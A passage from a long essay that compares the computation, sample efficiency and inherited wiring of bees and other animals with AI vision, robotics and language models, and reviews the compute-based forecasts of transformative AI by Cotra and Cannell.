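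The estimate of the network's compute is a much bigger problem. Shor did not know how to calculate it from the published design, and instead scaled down a figure for ResNet-18, a different image network. ResNet-18 shrinks a picture sharply before most of its layers process it, but the first block of Lee's network works on the full 32 by 32 grid. Lee's network has four blocks of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels. Adding up the layers gives about 5 × 10⁸ multiplications per picture, each with an addition, or about 10⁹ FLOP, which is 50 times Shor's figure.

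A bee in the maze also looks at five pictures, one sample and four options, while Shor counted the network's compute for only one. With both corrections, the network needs 5 × 10⁹ FLOP for the bee's task, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 4. Given how uncertain the bee's FLOP/s are, a ratio of 4 is too small to show which of the two uses less compute. Lee's network was also not designed to minimise compute. One reader of the post had reduced the compute used by similar networks at least tenfold, with little loss of accuracy, by methods such as storing parameters as 8-bit numbers. The evidence therefore fits Cotra's loose claim that bees and vision models use similar amounts of compute better than it fits a thousandfold difference.

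### Eighty rewards against tens of thousands of photographs

Each bee had three days of training and about 80 rewarded visits before the tests, so she had seen each sample picture many times and was not a few-shot learner in the strict sense. Shor suspects that bees need the repetition to grasp what the task is, and that they learn the pictures faster. A 2005 experiment by Adrian Dyer and colleagues, who trained bees to recognise a human face, gives some support for slow learning. Their bees did reasonably well only after about 30 choices, and kept improving over roughly a hundred.

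Lee's network needed far more examples than the bees did. It trained on tens of thousands of labelled photographs, arranged in rounds of the same kind of task it was later tested on. The bees had practised only exact matching, but extended it to matching kinds of picture without any training in categories. The bees were orders of magnitude more sample-efficient, at least counting only what each bee saw in its own life.

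### What else the bee's brain is for

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we should expect a network built for one task to beat an animal that evolved to do many. Bees use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, whereas the network needs only features that help it classify. Bees may also cope better with unfamiliar kinds of image, such as stylised drawings. Another reader doubted this, recalling that bees were poor at abstract shapes. Shor responded by pointing to experiments in which bees learned to sort symmetrical from asymmetrical patterns with about 85 per cent accuracy.

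Shah's last objection is that the bees' scores may partly reflect motivation. A bee might be able to classify 90 per cent of the pictures correctly but fly to the right tube only 60 per cent of the time, because she sometimes wants to do something else. Researchers can't separate ability from motivation using landing counts alone. Poor motivation would explain the equal scores on identical and similar pictures as well as poor eyesight would.

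Shor had used the factor of 1,000 to adjust a forecast of when AI will transform the economy. Shah guessed that a factor of about 20 would be fairer for that purpose, because a model with such broad effects would have to do many things. Shah was correcting what the bee result implies about humans, and did not recalculate how much compute the bee or the network uses. Because Shah's figure is Shor's 1,000 divided by 50, the recount above would lower it further. Dividing a ratio of 4 by the same 50 would even mean that the animal uses less compute than the model, but neither number is reliable enough to support that conclusion.

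### Image classifiers and the human visual cortex

Carlsmith made a similar comparison for humans. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. With five guesses among a thousand categories, it finds the right one about 95 per cent of the time, as did a human volunteer who took the same test. People can recognise around ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

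To get from there to a whole brain, one has to decide what share of the brain does this job and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to do it as well as a person in every respect:

whole brain ≈ 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × increase for human quality ÷ share of the brain

| | Share of visual cortex at work | Share of the whole brain | Increase for human quality | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
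| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The high case assumes 1 per cent of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But V1 does more than process pictures. In one set of 307 neurons from monkey V1, the picture on display explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith worries that asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

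The result also depends on which machine task one picks. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and outlines several objects in a picture, takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. The classifiers also reached "human level" only on familiar kinds of photograph. On ObjectNet, a collection of ordinary objects in unusual positions, the classifiers of 2019 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on their usual tests. The estimate is still useful as a rough check on the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If that range were far too low, the estimate could reach the true figure only if the classifier replaced an implausibly small part of the cortex.

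Both comparisons date from 2020 and early 2021, when vision models usually sorted photographs into a fixed list of categories or learned new categories from a few examples. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, had learned from 400 million captioned pictures and could sort photographs into categories named in words, with no labelled examples. For general models, recognition is now a small part of longer tasks, such as reading a chess position through a robot's camera and then making the winning move. These models are also vastly larger than Lee's network, so their success is much weaker evidence of what a model with a bee's storage could do.

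### The case for insects as pilots

Flying, walking and handling objects were long the strongest examples for the view that insects outperform AI. Marshall and Barron argued for that view in 2024. Extrapolating from the fly, they estimate that a honeybee has fewer than half a billion synapses, yet it navigates over several kilometres and harvests food from scattered flowers. It can fly without practice and learns its surroundings in about twenty minutes of flights around the hive. Marshall and Barron write that transformers need enormous training sets and often a wireless link to a distant computer, and remain unreliable outside their training data.

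One proposed explanation for the difference between trained models and animals is their structure. A transformer starts out as a stack of identical blocks, whereas an insect's brain has separate modules, each adapted to regularities in what it processes. One module detects the pattern of polarised light around the sun, and its layout preserves the pattern's geometry. It sends signals to a ring of neurons whose activity works like a compass needle.

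Marshall also works for Opteran Technologies, which builds robot software modelled on insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The comparison controls for very few differences. The robots and bees did not take the same test, and the transformers are language models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, whose training covers law and poetry as well as movement. For object detection, Marshall and Barron themselves cite networks with 10 to 80 million parameters, well below their estimate of the number of synapses in a bee's brain.

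### Small networks that fly and walk

A small neural network can beat champion human pilots at drone racing. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a system that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its steering network has two layers of 128 units, or about 21,000 parameters. It takes in 31 numbers, including the drone's speed and the position of the next gate, and outputs four that control thrust and rotation. It learned from 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on a desktop computer. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

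Swift and the human pilots flew the same kind of drone on the same course, but Swift also had readings from a motion sensor, which the pilots did not, and had trained for that one course. A larger, separate network found the gates in the camera image, so the 21,000 parameters cover only steering. No insect flew the course, but the races show that very fast flight on a known course needs less storage than any bee has. They did not test finding a new patch of flowers and getting home again, which is a different problem.

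Learning to walk can also take little compute. *nanoG1*, a developer's project, is a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It learned to walk in simulation, with no human movements to copy, in 58.9 seconds on one graphics chip. A chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could perform at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in that time, and some of those were used to simulate the physics. The first version took 6.1 hours to train, and the developer reduced that over six days by speeding up the simulator and the learning method.

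### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

A fairer way to compare general ability is to give AI agents the tests that psychologists give animals. Matthew Crosby and colleagues did this in a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Agents searched for food in a simulated arena, where they had to take detours, remember food that had gone out of sight or use objects as tools. Entrants could train their agents in the arena but did not see the tests in advance, and the winning agent passed fewer than half of them.

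In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged six to ten. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were clearly better at detours and hidden objects. Both groups did badly with tools. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let language models control the agent, and children still did better. The children and the agents had the same arena, view and goal, but the children already had years of experience with solid objects. None of the animals that inspired the tests has taken them in this form, so a crow's score on a real cylinder and an agent's score on a simulated one come from separate experiments.

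In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) ran similar trials on more recent language models, which steered a simulated four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks. In one task, the robot had to reach a visible goal behind invisible walls, much like an animal faced with a transparent barrier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent on this task, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 3 per cent. In another, the robot followed markers along a winding path and had to return to the start after the markers had vanished. Foraging bees and ants routinely make similar return trips. The best model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 54 out of 100 across all eleven tasks. Berman and colleagues report that the models still failed where a task required a stable memory of space.

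The newest models learn unfamiliar tasks very efficiently when no body is involved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human playing the same games on 96 per cent of levels. However, counting actions doesn't measure the computation behind each one, and because the games wait for each move, the player isn't under the time pressure that animals face.

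### A humanoid run by language models

In July 2026 Berman and colleagues found that no leading language model could control a humanoid robot without a pretrained movement controller underneath. None of them got the Unitree G1 up from the floor. Part of the difficulty is speed. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the experimenters paused the simulation while the model worked out its next command. A housefly corrects its course in 30 milliseconds, without any such pause.

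Four months later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine models on the same type of robot, also in simulation. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks, including carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

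OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart, and walking to a goal, which every model always managed. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In 90 attempts, the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

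All nine models had the same robot, tasks and practice, so the ranking among them is sound. It is a weaker guide to how they compare with animals, because no animal has a G1's body and several tasks need arithmetic or chess, which a bee cannot do. The models make decisions slowly and write programs that move the robot in between, so a success does not mean that a language model reacts as fast as an insect. Five practice runs is still very few. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported in June 2026 that robots usually learned a task from hundreds of demonstrations by a human operator. Astra needed only five practice runs partly because it had already had an enormous amount of training.

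Specialised robot models have been losing their lead over general ones. In October 2026 four general models took a simulated robot test called RoboColiseum, described in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. They beat the specialised models at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialised one was still better at opening doors and pouring. In one trial a model recognised a cooking pot but failed because it gripped the pot awkwardly. It succeeded after a hint to use the handles. A month later, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two language models above every specialised system in its index of robot control, although most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

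These results contradict the claim that language models are useless for controlling a body, but not the narrower claim that an insect does it with far less computation. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't tell how many parameters Astra uses to water a plant. Neither the drone's 21,000-parameter model nor the humanoid's much larger language model has done what a foraging bee does in an afternoon.

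## How much of an animal's behaviour comes from learning and how much from evolution?

A bee that learns a maze in 80 visits has a head start, as GPT-6.2 Astra does in its robot tasks, but the bee's comes from her genes. Comparing her training with a model's requires deciding whether to count her own life, the evolution of bees, or both. That choice can change the total by a factor of about 10²⁴.

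### A lifetime of operations

Lifetime compute is the easier total to work out. Each lifetime total in the table is the middle estimate of the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the time the animal has for learning.

| Animal | FLOP/s | Time | Lifetime compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 6 weeks as an adult | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Raven | 4 × 10¹³ | 3 years, roughly until it breeds | 4 × 10²¹ |
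| Human | 10¹⁵ | 30 years | 10²⁴ |

Over a lifetime, a human brain does about 20 million times as much computation as a bee's, because it is 77,000 times faster and a human lives 260 times longer. These totals are as uncertain as the FLOP/s estimates used to calculate them, so the bee's could be anywhere from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Comparing energy use gives a rough check that doesn't depend on FLOP/s. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that a whole human body, at 100 watts, uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters.

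### Adding up all of evolution

Cotra's estimate for evolution covers every nervous system that has ever existed:

evolution's compute ≈ seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at once × FLOP/s per animal

≈ 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a tiny worm like *C. elegans*. Nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than all living humans do. Because nematodes dominate the sum and every animal's ancestry goes back to the first neurons, the total is the same for a bee, a raven and a human, so it can't explain any difference between them.

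The figure of 10⁴ FLOP/s for a worm looks low. The formula that gave 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a bee gives about 3 × 10⁶ for a worm with 302 neurons, which would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴³.

Cotra treated 10⁴¹ FLOP as a cautious upper limit on the computation needed to train a human-level AI. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objected that this figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a rerun of evolution would likewise have to simulate whatever makes the animals' neurons fire. Ahuja and Schmidt collected and quantified this and other criticisms in a 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

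| Change to the estimate | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ |
| Add a world as detailed as *Minecraft* | 10⁴¹ (adds 5 × 10²⁷) |
| Add a simulation of the atmosphere | 10⁴¹ (adds at least 4 × 10²⁹) |
| Start from the energy the Earth receives | 10⁴⁵ |
| The same, at the energy efficiency of a human body or brain | at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Allow for luck | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulate every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

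The *Minecraft* figure is too small to matter, but one such world could not hold 10²¹ worms. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computing as simulating its neurons, the total would only double. At the other extreme, the 10⁶⁰ figure assumes that evolution depends on the position of every atom, and there is little reason to think it does.

The correction for luck is harder to dismiss. People can only observe a history in which people evolved, so evolution's success here doesn't show that it would usually succeed. If that success depended on a rare accident, a similar search might have to run many times. Ege Erdil, who also made the first of the energy estimates, puts the correction somewhere between nothing and a factor of a million.

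All of this concerns the computation needed to repeat evolution, which a developer doesn't have to do. Training a language model with a billion parameters takes as many operations as the world's worms, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, perform in 12 microseconds. The model learns to write sentences from that much computation, although evolution achieves nothing in 12 microseconds.

Natural selection wastes computation because it gets so little information from each life. The only feedback on everything an animal did is its number of offspring, which depends partly on chance. Training a language model gives feedback on every token and shows how to adjust every parameter. Population sizes also depend on the food supply rather than on how many animals a search needs. 10⁴¹ is therefore probably far too high an estimate of the computation needed to find a bee-like network with modern methods, even if it is too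 low for a faithful rerun of evolution.

### Born able to walk and hunt

Evolution has given animals many behaviours that they don't have to learn. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the further example of newly hatched turtles, which head straight for the sea.

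No learning method can explain much of what a colt does when it first walks, because it has had almost no experience by then. Zador was answering researchers who thought that animals must have a very powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience. That idea is reasonable for children, who see an enormous amount in their first year and hear the names of very little of it.

The best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

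Evolution favours innate behaviour because learning takes time. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is.

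Most behaviour is partly learned and partly evolved. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, using cells that each respond to a particular place. The ability to make the map is innate, but its content is learned. Similarly, a bee can fly without practice but has to learn where her hive is. We therefore can't give a single percentage for how much of her behaviour is learned, though Zador thinks most of what insects do is innate.

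### Is the genome big enough to list the wiring?

Whatever an animal inherits through its genes has to fit in its genome. Each unit of DNA is one of four kinds, so it holds at most 2 bits, and the 3 billion units of the human genome hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. A list of the brain's wiring would have to name the target of every synapse. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of the 10¹⁴ synapses in Zador's estimate would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

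The table gives the same calculation for other animals. The fly and bee figures count each connected pair of neurons once, and the bee's number of pairs is scaled up from the fly's. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) provides the worm's figure, which allows one bit for every possible pair of neurons.

| Animal | Genome, bits | List of the wiring, bits | Wiring divided by genome |
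|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | 0.0005 |
| Fruit fly | 3 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸ | about 1.5 |
| Honeybee | 5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | about 5 |
| Raven | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | about 100,000 |
| Human | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 |

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It is enormous in ravens and humans but slight in insects. Even if a bee has a billion synapses that must be specified separately, its wiring requires only about 40 times as much information as its genome can hold. For humans, *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of 10¹⁴ bits, one per synapse, and the genome is still about 17,000 times too small to specify the wiring.

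An insect's genome can't really spare the room for a list of the brain's connections either, because it also has to encode the rest of the body, so the insect's wiring must come largely from rules. A rule can be short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. Under other rules, a growing fibre connects to cells with a certain chemical marker. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model from which development generates the animal, rather than as a blueprint.

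In the fruit fly, the wiring rules seem to work largely by cell type. A table of which of the fly's 11,710 cell types connect to which would take 11,710², or about 1.4 × 10⁸, bits. That is a third the size of the full list of connections but still half the size of the genome, so the real rules must be more compact.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a network can pass through such a bottleneck and still work. They used a large network to do a task and a small "genome" network to generate the large one's parameters. In the version for handwritten digits, each unit in the large network has a ten-bit label. The genome network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for each connection builds the large network.

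The researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting parameters, and rebuilt the large network from the genome network. They repeated this cycle, then tested newly built large networks before any further learning.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Before learning | Fully trained, no compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
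| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a shooting game | 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | close to fully trained | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | – | 4.9-fold | close to fully trained | – |

The networks for digits and photographs scored about 10 per cent with random parameters. The digit network also scored about 10 per cent when the researchers shuffled the parameters its genome had produced, which shows that the arrangement of the connections mattered.

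All of these ratios except the cheetah's are larger than the bee's 5 to 40, but all are far below a human's 600,000. In principle, the smallest possible genome network grows much more slowly than the network it builds, so bigger networks could be easier to compress. But the networks in these experiments were many thousands of times smaller than a raven's brain.

Compression also changed what the networks learned. Without it, the simulated cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned nearly as much reward as running. The cheetah trained with compression ran normally and adapted faster to a 50 per cent increase in gravity. A genome that can hold only limited information may be unable to encode tricks that work in only one setting.

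Inheriting a genome doesn't always help a network learn a new task, though. A genome trained on digits made learning to recognise clothes slightly harder. But one trained on photographs sped up learning to read house numbers as much as copying the whole trained network did, while passing on 92 times fewer parameters.

In the experiment, what the large network learned in its "life" was written back into its genome. Animals can't inherit in quite this way. A bee's offspring, for example, don't inherit what she learned about flowers. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their results show that compact genomes for such tasks exist, but not how long natural selection would take to find them. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a closer imitation of evolution, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass searched over the probabilities that neurons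 of different types connect. The resulting networks of spiking neurons had some innate control of movement.

Later work has extended the method. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) lets one genome produce many different networks, because identical genes don't produce identical brains. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to networks with loops, and finds that heavily compressed networks do as well on two tasks as networks trained directly.

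### Is pretraining evolution, childhood or neither?

The long first stage of a language model's training is called pretraining. Afterwards, the model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. People who compare models with animals disagree about which of these stages corresponds to an animal's learning, and the estimate of the bee's "training compute" depends almost entirely on which one is chosen. The table compares the bee with the billion-parameter language model, and assumes that the prompt contains 80 examples of 1,000 tokens each.

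| What counts as the bee's training | Bee, FLOP | What counts as the model's | Model, FLOP | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 visits to a maze, 30 seconds each | 3 × 10¹³ | Reading 80 examples in a prompt | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Model, 5 times |
| Her adult life | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Pretraining | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Model, 2,400 times |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | Pretraining | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Bee, 8 × 10²⁰ times |

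Pretraining can be compared to childhood because both adjust connections through the experience of one individual, and both store particular facts that no genome contains, such as the way to a feeder or the capital of Mongolia. Unlike any animal, however, a model starts from random parameters.

That difference is the main reason to treat pretraining as evolution and the prompt as the animal's life. Pretraining is slow and produces general abilities, and a model then adapts quickly to whatever it meets. The analogy is weakest in how much gets passed on, because a model keeps every parameter from pretraining. A billion parameters of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, more than twice what the whole human genome can hold. Evolution also produced the brain's layout and its ways of learning, while developers choose a model's design, and the work of finding that design isn't counted in the model's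 training compute.

Learning from a prompt is also a poor match for learning over a lifetime. A model loses the contents of the prompt when the conversation ends, unless something saves them, whereas a bee remembers a flower for days. Olin-Ammentorp points out that people learn on many timescales at once, from seconds for a short-term memory to months for a skill, and have no separate phases for training and use.

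Zador's answer seems the most accurate. Animals learn in two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and the individual's life as the inner one, and training a network from scratch has to do both. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning". On this view, the bee's 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP leaves out most of the process that produced her, while the 10⁴¹ FLOP includes a vast amount of computation that a better search wouldn't need. The computation needed to make a bee from a random start lies somewhere between these totals, but we can't tell where from either of them.

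### Why do animals need so few examples?

Sample efficiency depends on the same choice. Honeybees learned to recognise a face reasonably well after about 30 choices, and four of seven New Caledonian crows used two sticks to get the meat on their first trial. By contrast, the Sokoban network trained on 250 million moves, and a system Zador mentions for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking one question a second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers.

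The network that Shor compared with bees shows how much of this gap can come from what a learner already has. Once trained, it needed only one example of a new category, which made it more sample-efficient than the bees if only that last step is counted. In lecture slides, Zador goes further and claims that animal learning is no better than machine learning, and that animals do well because of their innate structure.

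The genome experiments support only part of this claim. Networks built from a compact genome started at a higher level, but then improved at the same rate as a randomly wired network that had reached that level by training. For an animal to learn quickly as well as start well, evolution would have to supply good learning rules in addition to good connections, and Shuvaev and colleagues didn't try to evolve learning rules.

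In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts two other explanations for why people need so much less data than language models. The first is that people take in far more data than it seems, because the eyes deliver so much. Gwern replies that most of this data is repetitive, and that blind and deaf people are often just as intelligent. The second is that children choose what to learn from, whereas *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes most networks as passive consumers of data. Gwern replies that children will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

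Gwern also argues that networks are not such bad learners when the comparison is fair. One example is an experiment in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared what the chicks and a transformer could recognise. If the two did about equally well, the network's learning was at least as good as the chick's, because the chick hatched with a working visual system.

Gwern suggests that brains generalise well because they have far more connections than they need, and that much larger networks with a different training method could do the same. This is speculative, and it can't fully explain insects, since a bee has roughly as many synapses as a small language model has parameters and still learns a new flower in a few visits.

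## Does total training compute predict what animals and models can do?

In 2022 the AI writer Jacob Cannell proposed leaving evolution out and ranking every brain and every network by one number, the computation it does while it learns:

ability ∝ operations per second × training time

An animal's total training compute is its lifetime compute up to adulthood, and a model's is the compute used to train it. Cannell added the condition that the system must have a flexible, efficient design and way of learning, and enough storage for what it learns. Under that condition, a raven, a language model and a program that plays Go should all fit on one scale. This claim is much bolder than Cotra's remark about bees and vision models, because a forecaster who believed it could predict what AI will do from how much developers will spend on training.

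### Cannell's table

Cannell estimated total training compute for 17 brains, parts of brains and networks. For most of the animals, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second for each, then by the time the animal takes to mature. A bee has 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, so its total is about 10¹⁷ operations. The human figure assumes 30 years of learning. The last column below replaces the 100 operations per second with one, which is closer to how often a neuron fires.

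| System | Cannell's total | Total at one operation per synapse per second |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| AlexNet, which sorts photographs | 5 × 10¹⁷ | same |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 5 × 10²⁰ | same |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| VPT, which plays *Minecraft* | 5 × 10²² | same |
| GPT-3, a language model | 3 × 10²³ | same |
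| Human | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |

Cannell's own notes put the average human firing rate at about one spike per second. Cannell uses the higher figure because a typical artificial network processes all its connections at every step, and counts a brain as if it did the same. This is defensible, but it moves every animal up by a factor of 100 relative to every model. Without this adjustment, AlphaGo outranks a raven and GPT-3 outranks a human. The order among the animals is the same in both columns, as is the order among the networks. The adjustment changes only how animals rank against networks, which is the comparison a forecaster needs.

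### Could the ranking have failed?

A ranking by compute is evidence for the rule only if someone has ranked the same systems by ability without looking at the compute. Cannell asked readers to imagine a committee of experts doing this and called the order of the six whole brains obvious, but no committee actually ranked them. The table has short labels instead of scores, and the bee and the lizard share the label "General Robot".

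Training compute, neuron counts and synapse counts all rank worm, bee, lizard, cat, raven and human in the same order. Few people would dispute that order, but it isn't evidence that compute matters more than brain size. Testing that requires an animal with a small brain that matures slowly, and the table contains none. The Nile crocodile would be one such animal, with 83 million neurons and at least ten years to maturity. If it has 1,000 synapses per neuron, as Cannell assumed for the cat, its brain performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations by maturity, slightly more than that of a cat with 1.2 billion neurons. Crocodiles may be as capable as cats, but few researchers have tested them.

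Cannell did discuss one difficult case outside the table. If the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, it may have more synapses than a human, and the rule would place it close to humans in ability. Cannell answered that pilot whales mature faster, that the open ocean offers less to learn and hardly any use for tools, and that a huge animal can easily support a large brain. If the neuron count is as inflated as the minke whale's seems to have been, the whale needs no special explanation. Maturing faster reduces training compute, but how much the environment offers to learn is a separate factor. Cannell makes a similar exception for humans, who learn through language what earlier generations found out. Both exceptions make ability depend on what there is to learn as well as on compute.

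Cannell admitted that the networks are harder to rank than the animals, because most of them do only one thing. Comparing Chinchilla with GPT-3 does favour compute over size, because Chinchilla is the better model and had twice the training compute but fewer than half as many parameters. Cannell's table ends with an entry for the computers that produced the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They did the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times the figure for a human, without learning anything, which is why the rule needs its condition about efficient learning. That condition also makes the rule very hard to refute, because one can say of any disappointing system that it learned inefficiently.

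Cannell then extended the growth in training compute into the future and read off when AI would be about as capable as each animal:

- a roundworm in the mid-1990s
- a honeybee between 2012 and 2016
- a raven between 2016 and 2024
- a human between 2026 and 2032

Cannell also gave a 75 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2032. In 2022, the first two dates had passed and the third nearly had, so only the 2032 estimate was a forecast made well in advance.

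### From a brain to a date

Cotra's biological anchors, from 2020, involve more steps and allow for much more uncertainty. Each anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The main anchors start from the compute the brain uses per second. Cotra took this to be about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for humans and assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Dividing that figure by the compute used per parameter gives the model's size. The billion-parameter model that writes five tokens a second uses 10 FLOP/s per parameter, so a model with the same ratio running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have 10¹⁵ parameters.

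The size then gives the amount of training data, at roughly one data point per parameter. How much computation a data point takes depends on how long the model has to act before it finds out how well it did, which Cotra called the horizon. In predicting the next word this takes about a second, but someone learning to run a company might wait months. So

training compute ≈ FLOP/s × horizon in seconds × number of data points

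The table uses the round numbers above. Its costs are calculated for an assumed chip that has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, runs at 40 per cent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

| Horizon | Training compute, FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³¹ | $14 trillion |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10³⁴ | $14 quadrillion |
| 10⁶ seconds (12 days) | 10³⁷ | $14 quintillion |

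Even the cheapest of these runs would cost more than a tenth of the world's yearly economic output, so the forecast depends on how quickly the cost falls. Cotra assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that developers would spend more over time. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer would pay for the run that the anchor requires.

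Cotra used six anchors to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. She gave 65 per cent of the weight to the three anchors based on horizon length, 5 per cent to a human lifetime of computation, and 10 per cent each to the size of the genome and the whole of evolution. She reserved the last 10 per cent for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

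Cannell's rule amounts to keeping only the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave the least weight. Cannell rejected the horizon altogether, arguing that if it mattered, researchers would already see its effect when they measure how models improve with scale. Cannell also argued that both brains and networks avoid long waits for feedback by constantly making small predictions.

### How bees moved the forecast

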